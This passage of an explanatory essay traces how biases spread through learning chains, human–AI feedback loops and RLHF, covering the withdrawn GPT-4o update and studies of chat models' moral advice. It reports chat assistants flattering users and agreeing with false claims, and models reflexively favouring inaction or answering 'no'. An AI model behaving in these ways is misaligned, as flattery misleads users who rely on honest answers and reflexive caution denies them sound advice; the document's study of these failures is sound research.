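Cheating now spreads whenever *B* is larger than *D*(1 − 2*p*). If *D* is 0.5 and *B* is 0.2, it spreads when more than 30% of traders cheat. If nobody conforms, cheating spreads whenever it brings any profit.

*B* measures how much a cheat gains from cheating and doesn't include what customers lose. Copying the successful can therefore eliminate habits that ruin the people who have them, such as drinking at work, but spread habits that ruin others.

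The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has studied a related rule, copying people whom others admire. This makes sense for beginners who can't yet judge skill directly. But they also can't tell which habits made an admired person good at their work, so they may copy many of them. An admired surgeon might pass on a habit of humiliating nurses along with her operating technique.

Learners can also use their own experience to correct what they copied. A villager who was taught that strangers never return a favor can test this by helping one. But if he follows the rule, he never helps a stranger and never learns that the rule is wrong. Experience also reveals harm to oneself more readily than harm to others. A trader soon notices that honesty costs him money, but he may never learn that cheating his customers left some of them unable to afford dinner.

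### When learners can choose a better teacher

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested success-based copying with 3,450 people. Participants had to put an unknown sequence of numbers in order, and they passed their solutions down 12 generations in 20 separate populations. Some discovered sorting methods that computer scientists already knew.

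The complex methods survived when participants could choose whom to learn from. When they couldn't, those methods often died out, and the populations settled on less effective ones that were easy to pass on. In some groups, learners could see how much each teacher had earned, according to *Experiments show efficient strategies evolve better over generations* (2022), a report on the science news site Phys.org.

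The chains drifted toward what was easy to learn when learners could not choose their teacher, much as Griffiths and Kalish's theory predicts. Earnings helped because they measured skill at sorting, which was worth preserving. If the task had been to run a market stall, learners who were free to copy the best-paid teacher could have preserved a clever way of cheating.

### Stereotypes that nobody started with

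Martin, Hutchison and colleagues (2014), in *The spontaneous formation of stereotypes via cumulative cultural evolution*, showed that a chain of learners can produce stereotypes from random information. They drew 27 aliens, each with one of three colors, one of three shapes and one of three ways of moving, and randomly gave each alien six personality traits from a list of 48. The first student in a chain studied 13 of the aliens and their traits, then picked six traits for each of the 27, including the 14 the student had not studied. The next student studied 13 of the first student's answers. The researchers ran 24 chains of seven students each and did not tell the students about the chains until the end.

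| | First student | Seventh student |
|---|---|---|
| Different traits used, out of 48 | 39 | 22 |
| Answers that matched the previous student's | 15% | 46% |

The students got better at the task because it became easier. Aliens that looked alike came to share traits, so a student could guess the traits of an alien they had never studied. By the end of one chain, blue aliens were mostly sensible and successful, and green ones were vulgar.

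None of this came from the original descriptions. Only 13% of the seventh students' answers matched the random traits at the start of their chain, and guessing would have matched about 12%. Yet the last students in the chains were fairly accurate when compared with the student before them. This shows why Taori and Hashimoto compare every version of a model with the original human data.

The stereotypes formed even though nobody in the experiment disliked green aliens. Martin and colleagues attribute them to ordinary limits of memory, since people remember a group's similarities better than its differences. In later experiments, the same drift occurred with objects in place of aliens, and color stopped dominating the stereotypes when the researchers made it less noticeable.

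The flaw here is one of memory, but it could easily become a moral one. An employer who rejected green applicants as vulgar would be treating them unfairly because of a belief that had no basis in anything a green alien had done. Stereotypes about real groups could be worse, because some people profit from them or enjoy them. But people who meet members of a real group can notice that the stereotype is wrong, which the students had no chance to do.

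The stereotypes also leveled off around the fourth student, well below the point where an alien's appearance would have completely determined its traits. Students still described the aliens partly as individuals, and once the simple patterns had formed, students passed those patterns on with fewer changes.

### People who were paid to see one color

Some biases serve the interests of the person who has them. To create such a bias, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, showed people 100 blue and green dots for a second and asked which color was more common. Everyone earned money for correct answers, and some people also earned a bonus for every dot of one color, whatever they answered. The bonus gave them no reason to change their answers. Each color was in the majority in half the pictures, but people working alone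 chose their bonus color 56.2% of the time.

Other participants, who first saw how a previous group of eight had answered, chose the paid color 61.8% of the time. They were right 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.8% for people working alone, so seeing other people's answers made them both more accurate and more biased.

Hardy and colleagues explain both effects with one equation. If *k* of the *n* people in the previous group answered green, the log-odds that the next person answers green are

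- *α*(*k* − *n*/2) + *γ* + *β*

where *γ* is the evidence in the picture, *β* is the person's own bias and *α* is how much weight they give to others. Suppose the picture is evenly balanced and *β* is 0.25, which alone makes green 56% likely. If five of the eight previous people answered green and *α* is also 0.25, the log-odds double to 0.5 and green becomes 62% likely. The bias counts twice, once in the person's own perception and once in the answers of people who share it. The evidence counts twice in the same way, which is why accuracy improves too.

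Hardy and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by changing which previous answers people saw. Their method estimates how biased each person is, then gives more weight to answers that go against that person's bias. Suppose someone answers green 80% of the time when the wider population would answer green 50% of the time. Each green answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and each blue answer gets 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. A new sample drawn with these weights should be about half green. The method doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

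| | Chose the color that paid them | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Saw the previous group's answers | 56.7% | 63.0% |
| Saw reweighted answers | 54.5% | 62.1% |

The reweighting removed about four fifths of the added bias and kept most of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in a third experiment, in which the most biased people's answers were most likely to reach others.

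However, half the groups in these two experiments earned their bonus for green dots and half for blue, so the population was balanced. If everyone had earned it for green, the population would have leaned toward green too, and reweighting toward its average would have left that bias in place. The method works against biases that differ between groups, but probably not against ones that all groups share.

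A wrong answer about dots harms nobody, so this was not a moral failing. But a similar bias may lead a doctor who owns shares in a drug company to believe sincerely that its drug works. If she consults colleagues who own the same shares, their agreement will reassure her more than it should. Hardy and colleagues caution that changing what people see may shift their views less on topics tied to their identity.

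### A machine in the chain

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, studied a chain of learners with a machine in the middle. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on these answers classified 65% of new groups as more sad.

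The classifier amplified the bias because the labels were noisy. People had been right only 63% of the time. When Glickman and Sharot trained the classifier on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, it reproduced the bias exactly. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it classified every group as more sad. As in the cashier example, nothing in the pictures predicted the label.

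New participants then judged faces and saw the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. The answers they gave before seeing the classifier's became steadily more biased over 300 trials. To find out why, the researchers also misled some participants about whose answers they were seeing.

| Whose answers people saw | Whose answers they thought they were | "More sad" answers, first 50 trials | Last 50 trials |
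|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's | Classifier's | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Classifier's | A person's | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People's | Classifier's | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People's | A person's | no clear change over the trials | |

Both the classifier's stronger bias and people's respect for the classifier seem to have mattered. When people saw an answer that disagreed with their own, they switched 33% of the time if they knew it came from the classifier, but only 11% of the time if they knew it came from a person.

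The experiment went around the loop only once. Nobody trained a second classifier on the newly biased answers, so we don't know whether the bias would have kept growing. The first 50 people also partly corrected themselves with practice, answering "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block of trials and 52% after that.

People can also learn better judgment from a machine. In another task, people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points after they worked with an accurate algorithm. The same people also worked with a biased algorithm, which influenced their answers just as much, but they believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

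One of Glickman and Sharot's experiments examined a bias closer to a moral flaw than the perceptual error of misjudging a sad face. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men, though men of all races make up only about 44% of financial managers in the United States. Asked to pick the most likely financial manager from six faces, participants chose the White man 32% of the time before seeing these images and 38% of the time afterward. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

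Participants gave their second set of answers soon after seeing the pictures, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. They were also guessing who holds a job, not deciding who should get one. Still, a manager with this stereotype in mind might interview a White man and overlook an equally good Black woman, as the assessors at St George's did.

Language models may, in the same way, strengthen people's prejudice about competence based on faces. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (2026) found that GPT-4o and other models judged people's competence from their faces, and that this bias was larger in the models than in people. The bias also appeared in simulated hiring decisions. A recruiter who used such a model every day would be in much the same position as Glickman and Sharot's participants.

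### Keeping a machine's mistakes after it is gone

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making a machine's mistakes after they stop receiving its advice. Participants looked at pictures of cells and decided whether a patient had an invented disease. For half of them, the patient had the disease if dark cells outnumbered light ones, and for the other half, if light cells outnumbered dark ones. Some participants also saw advice supposedly from an AI system, which was always wrong on one kind of picture, with 40% of the cells in one color and 60% in the other, and right on the rest.

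In one experiment, people with the advice made mistakes on 35% of these pictures, compared with 6% for people without it. When the advice stopped, their error rate fell to 18%, more than three times the other group's 5%. In the next experiment, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33%. People also made the same mistake on pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the system had never advised them on.

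Practicing the task first and noticing the system's mistakes gave people little protection from its bias. People who first did the task alone made mistakes on 7% of the 40/60 pictures, but on 37% once they had the advice. In the same experiment, 81% of participants noticed that the system made mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) used the same kind of task and found that a warning reduced how much of the bias people picked up.

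The participants were students and online volunteers who had just learned the rule, and doctors with years of practice might resist bad advice better. The mistake also involved only counting cells. But if a system consistently underestimated the pain of Black patients, a nurse who learned from it could continue to undertreat their pain even after the hospital replaced the system.

AI can also affect people's conduct more directly. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering AI answers made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict or repair it.

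However, people do not adopt every solution a machine produces. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022) found that algorithms can improve performance in a chain of problem-solvers, but that human bias may stop the algorithms' solutions from being passed on. A fairer way of choosing job applicants could be lost this way if the people who had to pass it on found it strange.

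### Chains of language models

Training a language model on text that another model wrote creates a chain that may have no people in it after the first step. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* treats this as iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish's theory assumes ideal reasoners, which language models are not, but the paper cites earlier work that found similar drift in learners that, like language models, are trained by gradual adjustment. The drift requires only a learner that learns imperfectly and then imperfectly reproduces what it learned.

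According to the paper, the speed of the drift should depend on how much information gets through at each step. The paper also draws on experiments in which people passed an invented language down a chain. The language lost too many distinctions when nobody had to communicate with it, but kept enough structure to be useful when people did. By analogy, a chain of models might first lose the differences between individual members of a group, unless some later task depended on them. This is a guess, since the experiments concerned words, not moral judgments.

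Developers can also use a chain to find out a model's prior assumptions. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) does this without retraining. The model makes a prediction from examples in its prompt, and that prediction supplies the examples for the next round. If the theory holds, the answers eventually reflect the model's prior.

The same method might reveal a model's prejudice. A developer could start one chain with the decisions of a landlord who treats all applicants alike, and another with those of a landlord who turns away immigrants. If both chains ended up turning away immigrants 20% of the time, that figure would come from the model, because the chains started from different decisions. The developer would need to run the chains at a temperature of 1, because at a temperature near 0 the model would act like the villagers who always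 picked the likelier rule, and the chains could make its prejudice look much stronger than it is.

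## Chat assistants trained on human ratings, and flattery

In RLHF, a reward model learns from human ratings, and a chat assistant is then trained to score well on that reward model. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, the assistant can end up agreeing with almost anything. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with a user's stated view even when it is false or unsound.

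### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also from OpenAI, describes how the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

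OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, which the blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

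The account gives no weights for the signals, but made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.4 points above agreement, and the thumbs ratings score agreement 0.6 points above correction. Correction is ahead by 0.2 points if the main signal counts for 80% of the total, but agreement is ahead by 0.1 if the two signals count equally.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good before its release, but none of them measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, OpenAI released it because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Users' approval was part of both the training and the testing, so a taste for flattery could make the model sycophantic and also keep the tests from revealing it. Franglen had the same problem when he checked his admissions program against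 the assessors it imitated.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Several changes went into the update together, so the incident can't show how much the thumbs contributed.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found a preference for agreement in older ratings. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they studied 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset in which paid raters had picked the more helpful one. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being picked by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most influential features, though truthfulness also helped.

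They also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected the user or persuasively agreed with them. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

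These raters were judging replies to someone else's mistaken claim, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. Some probably chose the agreeing answer because they couldn't tell it was false. The agreeing answers were also unusually persuasive, because Sharma and colleagues picked the best of 4,096 attempts at each.

Newer evidence suggests the preference is weak and varies a lot. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

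| | Anthropic's paid raters | Users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models | Community Alignment, with raters in five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common result was that both answers agreed equally. Much of the preference for agreement was justified, because the user was right. But a reward model trained on these ratings may learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims. The bottom row also suggests that a taste for flattery depends on who rates the answers and what they think their job is, rather than being a fixed part of human nature.

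### How a small preference becomes a large one

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how training turns such preferences into behavior. Developers first fit a reward model to the ratings. The usual method assumes that the gap between two answers' scores determines how often raters prefer one to the other:

- reward of A − reward of B = ln(share who prefer A / share who prefer B)

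If 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 40% prefer a correction, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Developers then train the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. The ideal solution to this problem multiplies each answer's original probability by a weight and rescales the results so they add up to one:

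- new probability ∝ original probability × *e*^(*β* × reward)

*β* measures optimization pressure and increases as the penalty gets smaller. Suppose the original model agrees half the time. At *β* = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The assistant then agrees 88% of the time (7.6/8.6), although only 60% of raters preferred agreement.

| Share of raters who prefer agreement | *β* = 1 | *β* = 2 | *β* = 5 | *β* = 10 |
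|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 56% | 56% | 62% | 77% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 88% | 98% |

At *β* = 1, the assistant copies the raters' split. A higher *β* amplifies the flaw if most raters prefer agreement and corrects it if most prefer the truth. When the original model is evenly split, raising *β* has the same effect as lowering the temperature in the cashier example, where a 60% flaw became 69% at a temperature of 0.5. The 56% row shows roughly what the strongest features in Sharma and colleagues' data would produce.

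The rule covers any trait of an answer, including the side it takes in a moral dilemma:

- change in how common the trait is = covariance of the trait with *e*^(*β* × reward) ÷ average of *e*^(*β* × reward)

Both the covariance and the average are over the original model's answers. The trait becomes more common exactly when answers with the trait have larger weights on average than answers without it.

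The size of the change also depends on how often the model originally agreed. With the same raters and *β* = 5, a model that started at 10% agreement ends up at 46%, and one that started at 1% ends up at 7%. A model that is already sure of the facts therefore becomes only a little more sycophantic.

Using raters or questions from both sides of a debate would partly cancel a political bias, but it would not cancel a preference for agreement. Shapira and colleagues point out that raters can prefer agreement both when one user attacks a policy and when another defends it.

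Average scores can also mislead when the pressure is strong. Suppose answers start evenly split between agreement and correction. Every agreeing answer scores 1, 99 in 100 corrections score 0, and one in 100 is so clear and kind that it scores 3. Agreement scores far higher on average, and at *β* = 1 its share rises to 70%. At *β* = 5, the rare excellent corrections get so much weight that agreement's share falls below 1%.

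The made-up weights for OpenAI's signals matter in the same way. At *β* = 5, a model that started evenly split would agree 27% of the time if correction scored 0.2 points higher than agreement, and 62% of the time if agreement scored 0.1 points higher than correction.

### Testing the rule

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models trained on human ratings score agreement with a user's mistake above correction. They used factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

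They then had a different model answer each of the same prompts several times and kept the answer with the highest score. Drawing more answers per prompt, which strengthens the selection, made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on prompts where correction had scored higher.

This result is partly circular, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. It still shows that a reward gap measured on one model's answers can predict what happens to another model's answers. The gap may partly reflect how warm or confident the agreeing answers sounded, because Shapira and colleagues produced them by telling a model to support the user, and produced the correcting answers by telling it to put accuracy first.

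The rule could also explain earlier results that seem to conflict. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to select answers, stronger selection led to answers that repeated users' mistakes less often. But during Claude 2's training, the model came to repeat them more often. The two tests started from different models and used different prompts, so the scores could have favored agreement in one and correction in the other. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy before this stage of training began, so human ratings can't be its only source.

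### Penalizing agreement and choosing raters

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than in the original model, but it doesn't reduce the sycophancy the model started with. In the 60:40 example, the penalty is ln 1.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves the assistant agreeing half the time. They prove that this method changes the result of ordinary training less than any other way of preventing an increase.

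They have not tested this penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. It is still unknown whether the smallest sufficient penalty would preserve more of the training's benefits than a cruder one.

To apply it, developers need to know which user beliefs are false. If they penalized all agreement, the assistant would learn to contradict people who were right. They also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because an answer can support a false belief by leaving out the main objection. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

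Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that assistants become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. Someone who thinks muscle turns into fat will probably rate an answer that says so as correct, while a separate rater may know that it's false. Of the three groups that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, Chatbot Arena's users showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. These users normally judge answers to their own questions, so the result fits the conjecture, but the groups differ in many other ways.

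Separate raters would help less with a misconception that most people share, because many of them would believe it too.

### Errors that raters share

In the 2010s, researchers trained hate-speech detectors on tweets that people had labeled as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that several widely used datasets linked features of African American English with offensiveness, because the annotators were insensitive to differences in dialect. Models trained on the labels were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. Annotators who were made explicitly aware of a tweet's dialect were less likely to label it offensive.

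Companies that collect labels often check how much their raters agree, but this doesn't expose errors the raters share. Two raters who each wrongly mark harmless tweets as offensive 10% of the time, at random, agree on 82% of them, and so do two raters who are each wrong 90% of the time. A company that removed raters who often disagreed with the rest might remove the few who understood the dialect.

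A better test is to change the dialect but not the meaning, much as Collier changed only the applicant's sex and race. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) did this with 17 reward models, using computer rules to translate prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 became worse at predicting which answer was better, by 4 percentage points on average. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored the refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer that gave a PIN higher in the translated version.

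The reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the originals, perhaps partly because the translations sounded unnatural. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, nine of the 17 models scored the African American English version significantly higher and six scored it significantly lower. These tests also can't show whether a model learned prejudice from its raters or had seen too little of the dialect.

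Working conditions could also push many raters in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who spend their days reading about abuse or suicide may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Their illustrative shift is small, from 50% to 53%, but by Shapira and colleagues' formula it would become a shift from 50% to 65% at *β* = 5.

Raters who share a contractor, schedule and material may also become more alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less certain, but the shared shift would remain without it.

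All this is still a hypothesis. Most of the evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate violent or abusive content, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers. Researchers could test whether raters' preference for validating answers grows the longer they work with distressing material, but only the companies that employ the raters have the necessary records.

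### Written principles in place of ratings

Developers can also write a list of principles for how an assistant should behave and have a language model apply them. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, a model uses such a list to criticize and revise its own answers. A model can also compare answers in place of human raters. Developers often combine human and AI judgments. Claude 2's reward model, for example, was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness.

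Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that written prohibitions are safer than preferences. A rater who picks the better answer weighs accuracy, tone, length and much else in one choice, and can easily favor answers that agree with the user. A rule against inventing sources covers one thing, and someone can check whether an answer breaks it.

Having a judging model enforce rules works well against invented sources but less well against flattery. The model can enforce a rule against endorsing false claims only if it can identify which claims are false. If it makes the same mistake as the user, it will approve an answer that repeats it. A rule against demeaning people also depends on what the model classifies as demeaning, so it does not avoid the moral disagreements found in human ratings.

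Some evidence suggests that written instructions help. Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation it was scoring. But a rule has little effect if other rewards outweigh it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI's Spec, its document on how models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy when the company released the flattering update.

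The person or model that turns principles into scoring rules can also introduce a flaw. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring rules for 20 attractive values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a copy of a small Llama model on each set of rules, and other copies on rules that favored the opposite value.

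| Steps of training | Extra inappropriate agreement from rules that favored the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, models trained to promote the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite values and 37.9% for those with a neutral judge. The effect grew steadily but stayed small, even though the researchers had deliberately chosen values likely to encourage flattery. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effect went in both directions. Most of the model's sycophancy was present regardless of which rules it trained on.

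Written principles therefore remove the raters' flaws from this stage but add those of the people who write the principles and of the judging model. The writers may be a few colleagues with similar backgrounds, in which case their blind spots will not cancel out. The judging model learned from human writing and often also from human ratings, and Goel and colleagues found that model judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes similar to their own.

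The main advantage of written principles is that a company can publish them for outsiders to read and criticize, whereas nobody can read a preference hidden in a million ratings. At St George's, though, staff could have read the admissions program for years, and those who saw its penalties did not put a stop to them.

### How sycophantic assistants are now

Measured rates of flattery depend heavily on the test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages that invited inappropriate agreement, and rates of such agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48%. On average, models agreed with 34% of users who seemed closed to disagreement but only 14% of those who seemed open to it, so they may be least likely to correct the users who most need it.

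Placing a short profile of the user before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A different person's profile had little effect, so the models seem to have been responding to who the user was. Many assistants now remember details about their users, although real profiles may be less complete than these invented ones.

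Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 102 models from 17 companies, including leading products from September 2026. They told each model which way a user was leaning on 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, with no clear trend since 2024. This measure is broader than agreement with false claims, because a user who leans the right way may deserve support.

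Small changes in wording can also alter the scores. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models react differently when a user asks a question instead of making a claim, and warns that researchers seldom check their automated judges against human verdicts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check their judge, which agreed with people on about 92% of examples.

Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make some of these decisions, with or without advice from a chatbot. Advice from ordinary chatbots favored the option each person already leaned toward, but people who leaned in opposite directions still ended up closer together than those who got no advice. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the advice to leave people further apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic had no clear effect on how far apart people ended up.

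People also rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though the second difference could be due to chance. If raters like a moderate amount of flattery but dislike more, training on their ratings would make a blunt assistant more flattering and a fawning one less so. That may be why models have not become steadily more sycophantic since 2024, though companies have also been trying to reduce sycophancy.

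## Chat models' answers to moral dilemmas compared with people's

Fine-tuning and human ratings change many of a chat model's habits at once, so a test for one flaw, such as flattery, can miss changes in others. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave chat models and Americans the same moral dilemmas. The models were more generous than the people and more reluctant to act. Unlike the people, they also tended to answer "no" regardless of what that answer meant.

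### More generous and less willing to act

In the first of four studies, a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models answered 22 moral dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Nine of the dilemmas set a person's own interest against the good of a group, such as whether to save water during a drought. The other 13 set a moral rule against a better overall result, and included cases about assisted suicide and whistleblowing.

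In the first group of dilemmas, the models chose the altruistic option more often than people did. In the second group, they usually favored doing nothing, and more strongly than people did. If selfishness and a preference for inaction are both flaws, the models corrected people's selfishness and amplified their preference for inaction.

The two results may have the same cause. In the figures reported in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models were more altruistic than people only when altruism required no action. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it didn't. For example, they would almost always tell someone who hates a job that helps many people to stay in it.

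### Answering "no" to both questions

The second study, with 474 new participants, used reworded but logically equivalent versions of the dilemmas. In an example from 404 Media, you are on an important call and your roommate needs help. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you leave the call?" should answer "yes" to "Do you stay on the call?" Distinguishing a preference for inaction from a wish to help also requires a version in which you are already helping your roommate when the call is about to start.

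| Question | Always helps | Always does nothing | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the call: do you leave it to help? | yes | no | no |
| On the call: do you stay on it? | no | yes | no |
| Already helping: do you leave to join the call? | no | no | no |
| Already helping: do you stay and help? | yes | yes | no |

All three would answer the third question the same way, so that question alone reveals nothing about which tendency is at work.

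The models again preferred inaction, and most tended to answer "no" regardless of what it meant. The third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The yes-no wording shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

People generally have a bias toward inaction. Yeung pooled 21 samples in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* and found that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful inaction, by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, a large effect. But according to Dolan, the people in the Reddit study did not show the models' strong preference for inaction. How much the models amplified the human bias therefore depends on the dilemmas.

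The "no" bias is harder to trace to people, who tend to agree with whatever a question suggests. Survey researchers have long known of this effect, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, puts it at around 10%, citing earlier work.

### Where the biases came from

The fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version and Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. The chat version showed both biases strongly, but the base model and Centaur did not. Those two are closer to plain imitation, since the base model learned from people's writing and Centaur also learned from their answers in experiments. Cheung and colleagues conclude that the biases probably come from fine-tuning models as chatbots.

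This is good evidence but limited to one family of models. A base model that answered almost at random would also seem unbiased, so the comparison is convincing only if the base model's answers were reasonably consistent. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) studies the origins of cognitive biases in language models more generally and attributes them more to pretraining than to finetuning. That fits a preference for inaction, which a base model could pick up from human writing, better than it fits the "no" bias.

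The participants in these studies also weren't the people whose ratings trained the models. A rater who would quit a job might still rate a chatbot higher for advising against quitting, and training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model, as it does with flattery. The "no" bias could therefore come from what raters like to hear from a chatbot, even if they don't answer that way themselves. Researchers could test this by checking whether raters prefer the answer worded as a "no" when two answers give the same advice.

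The developers probably did want cautious models, in some sense. They don't want a chatbot to talk someone into a harmful act, and advising against a drastic step looks safe. Maximilian Maier, who co-wrote the study, told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should. But caution can't explain why a model answers "no" when that amounts to telling the user to go ahead.

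Braun found a shift toward "no" where caution hardly matters. He asked five chat models questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid or whether a sentence was a definition. In English, replacing two neutral options with "yes" and "no" increased the answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203%, depending on the model. He then asked whether the models disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement. Braun concludes that they still leaned toward "no", but all five said "no" less often than they had chosen the equivalent neutral option. In both cases, the models moved toward rejecting the suggested claim. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish. This looks more like a tendency to reject what an English question suggests than a moral attitude, and probably no developer intended it.

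### Is preferring inaction a flaw?

The "no" bias is a flaw by any moral standard, because it makes the advice depend on how the user phrases the question. The models' reluctance to act is more controversial, because someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it may approve of it.

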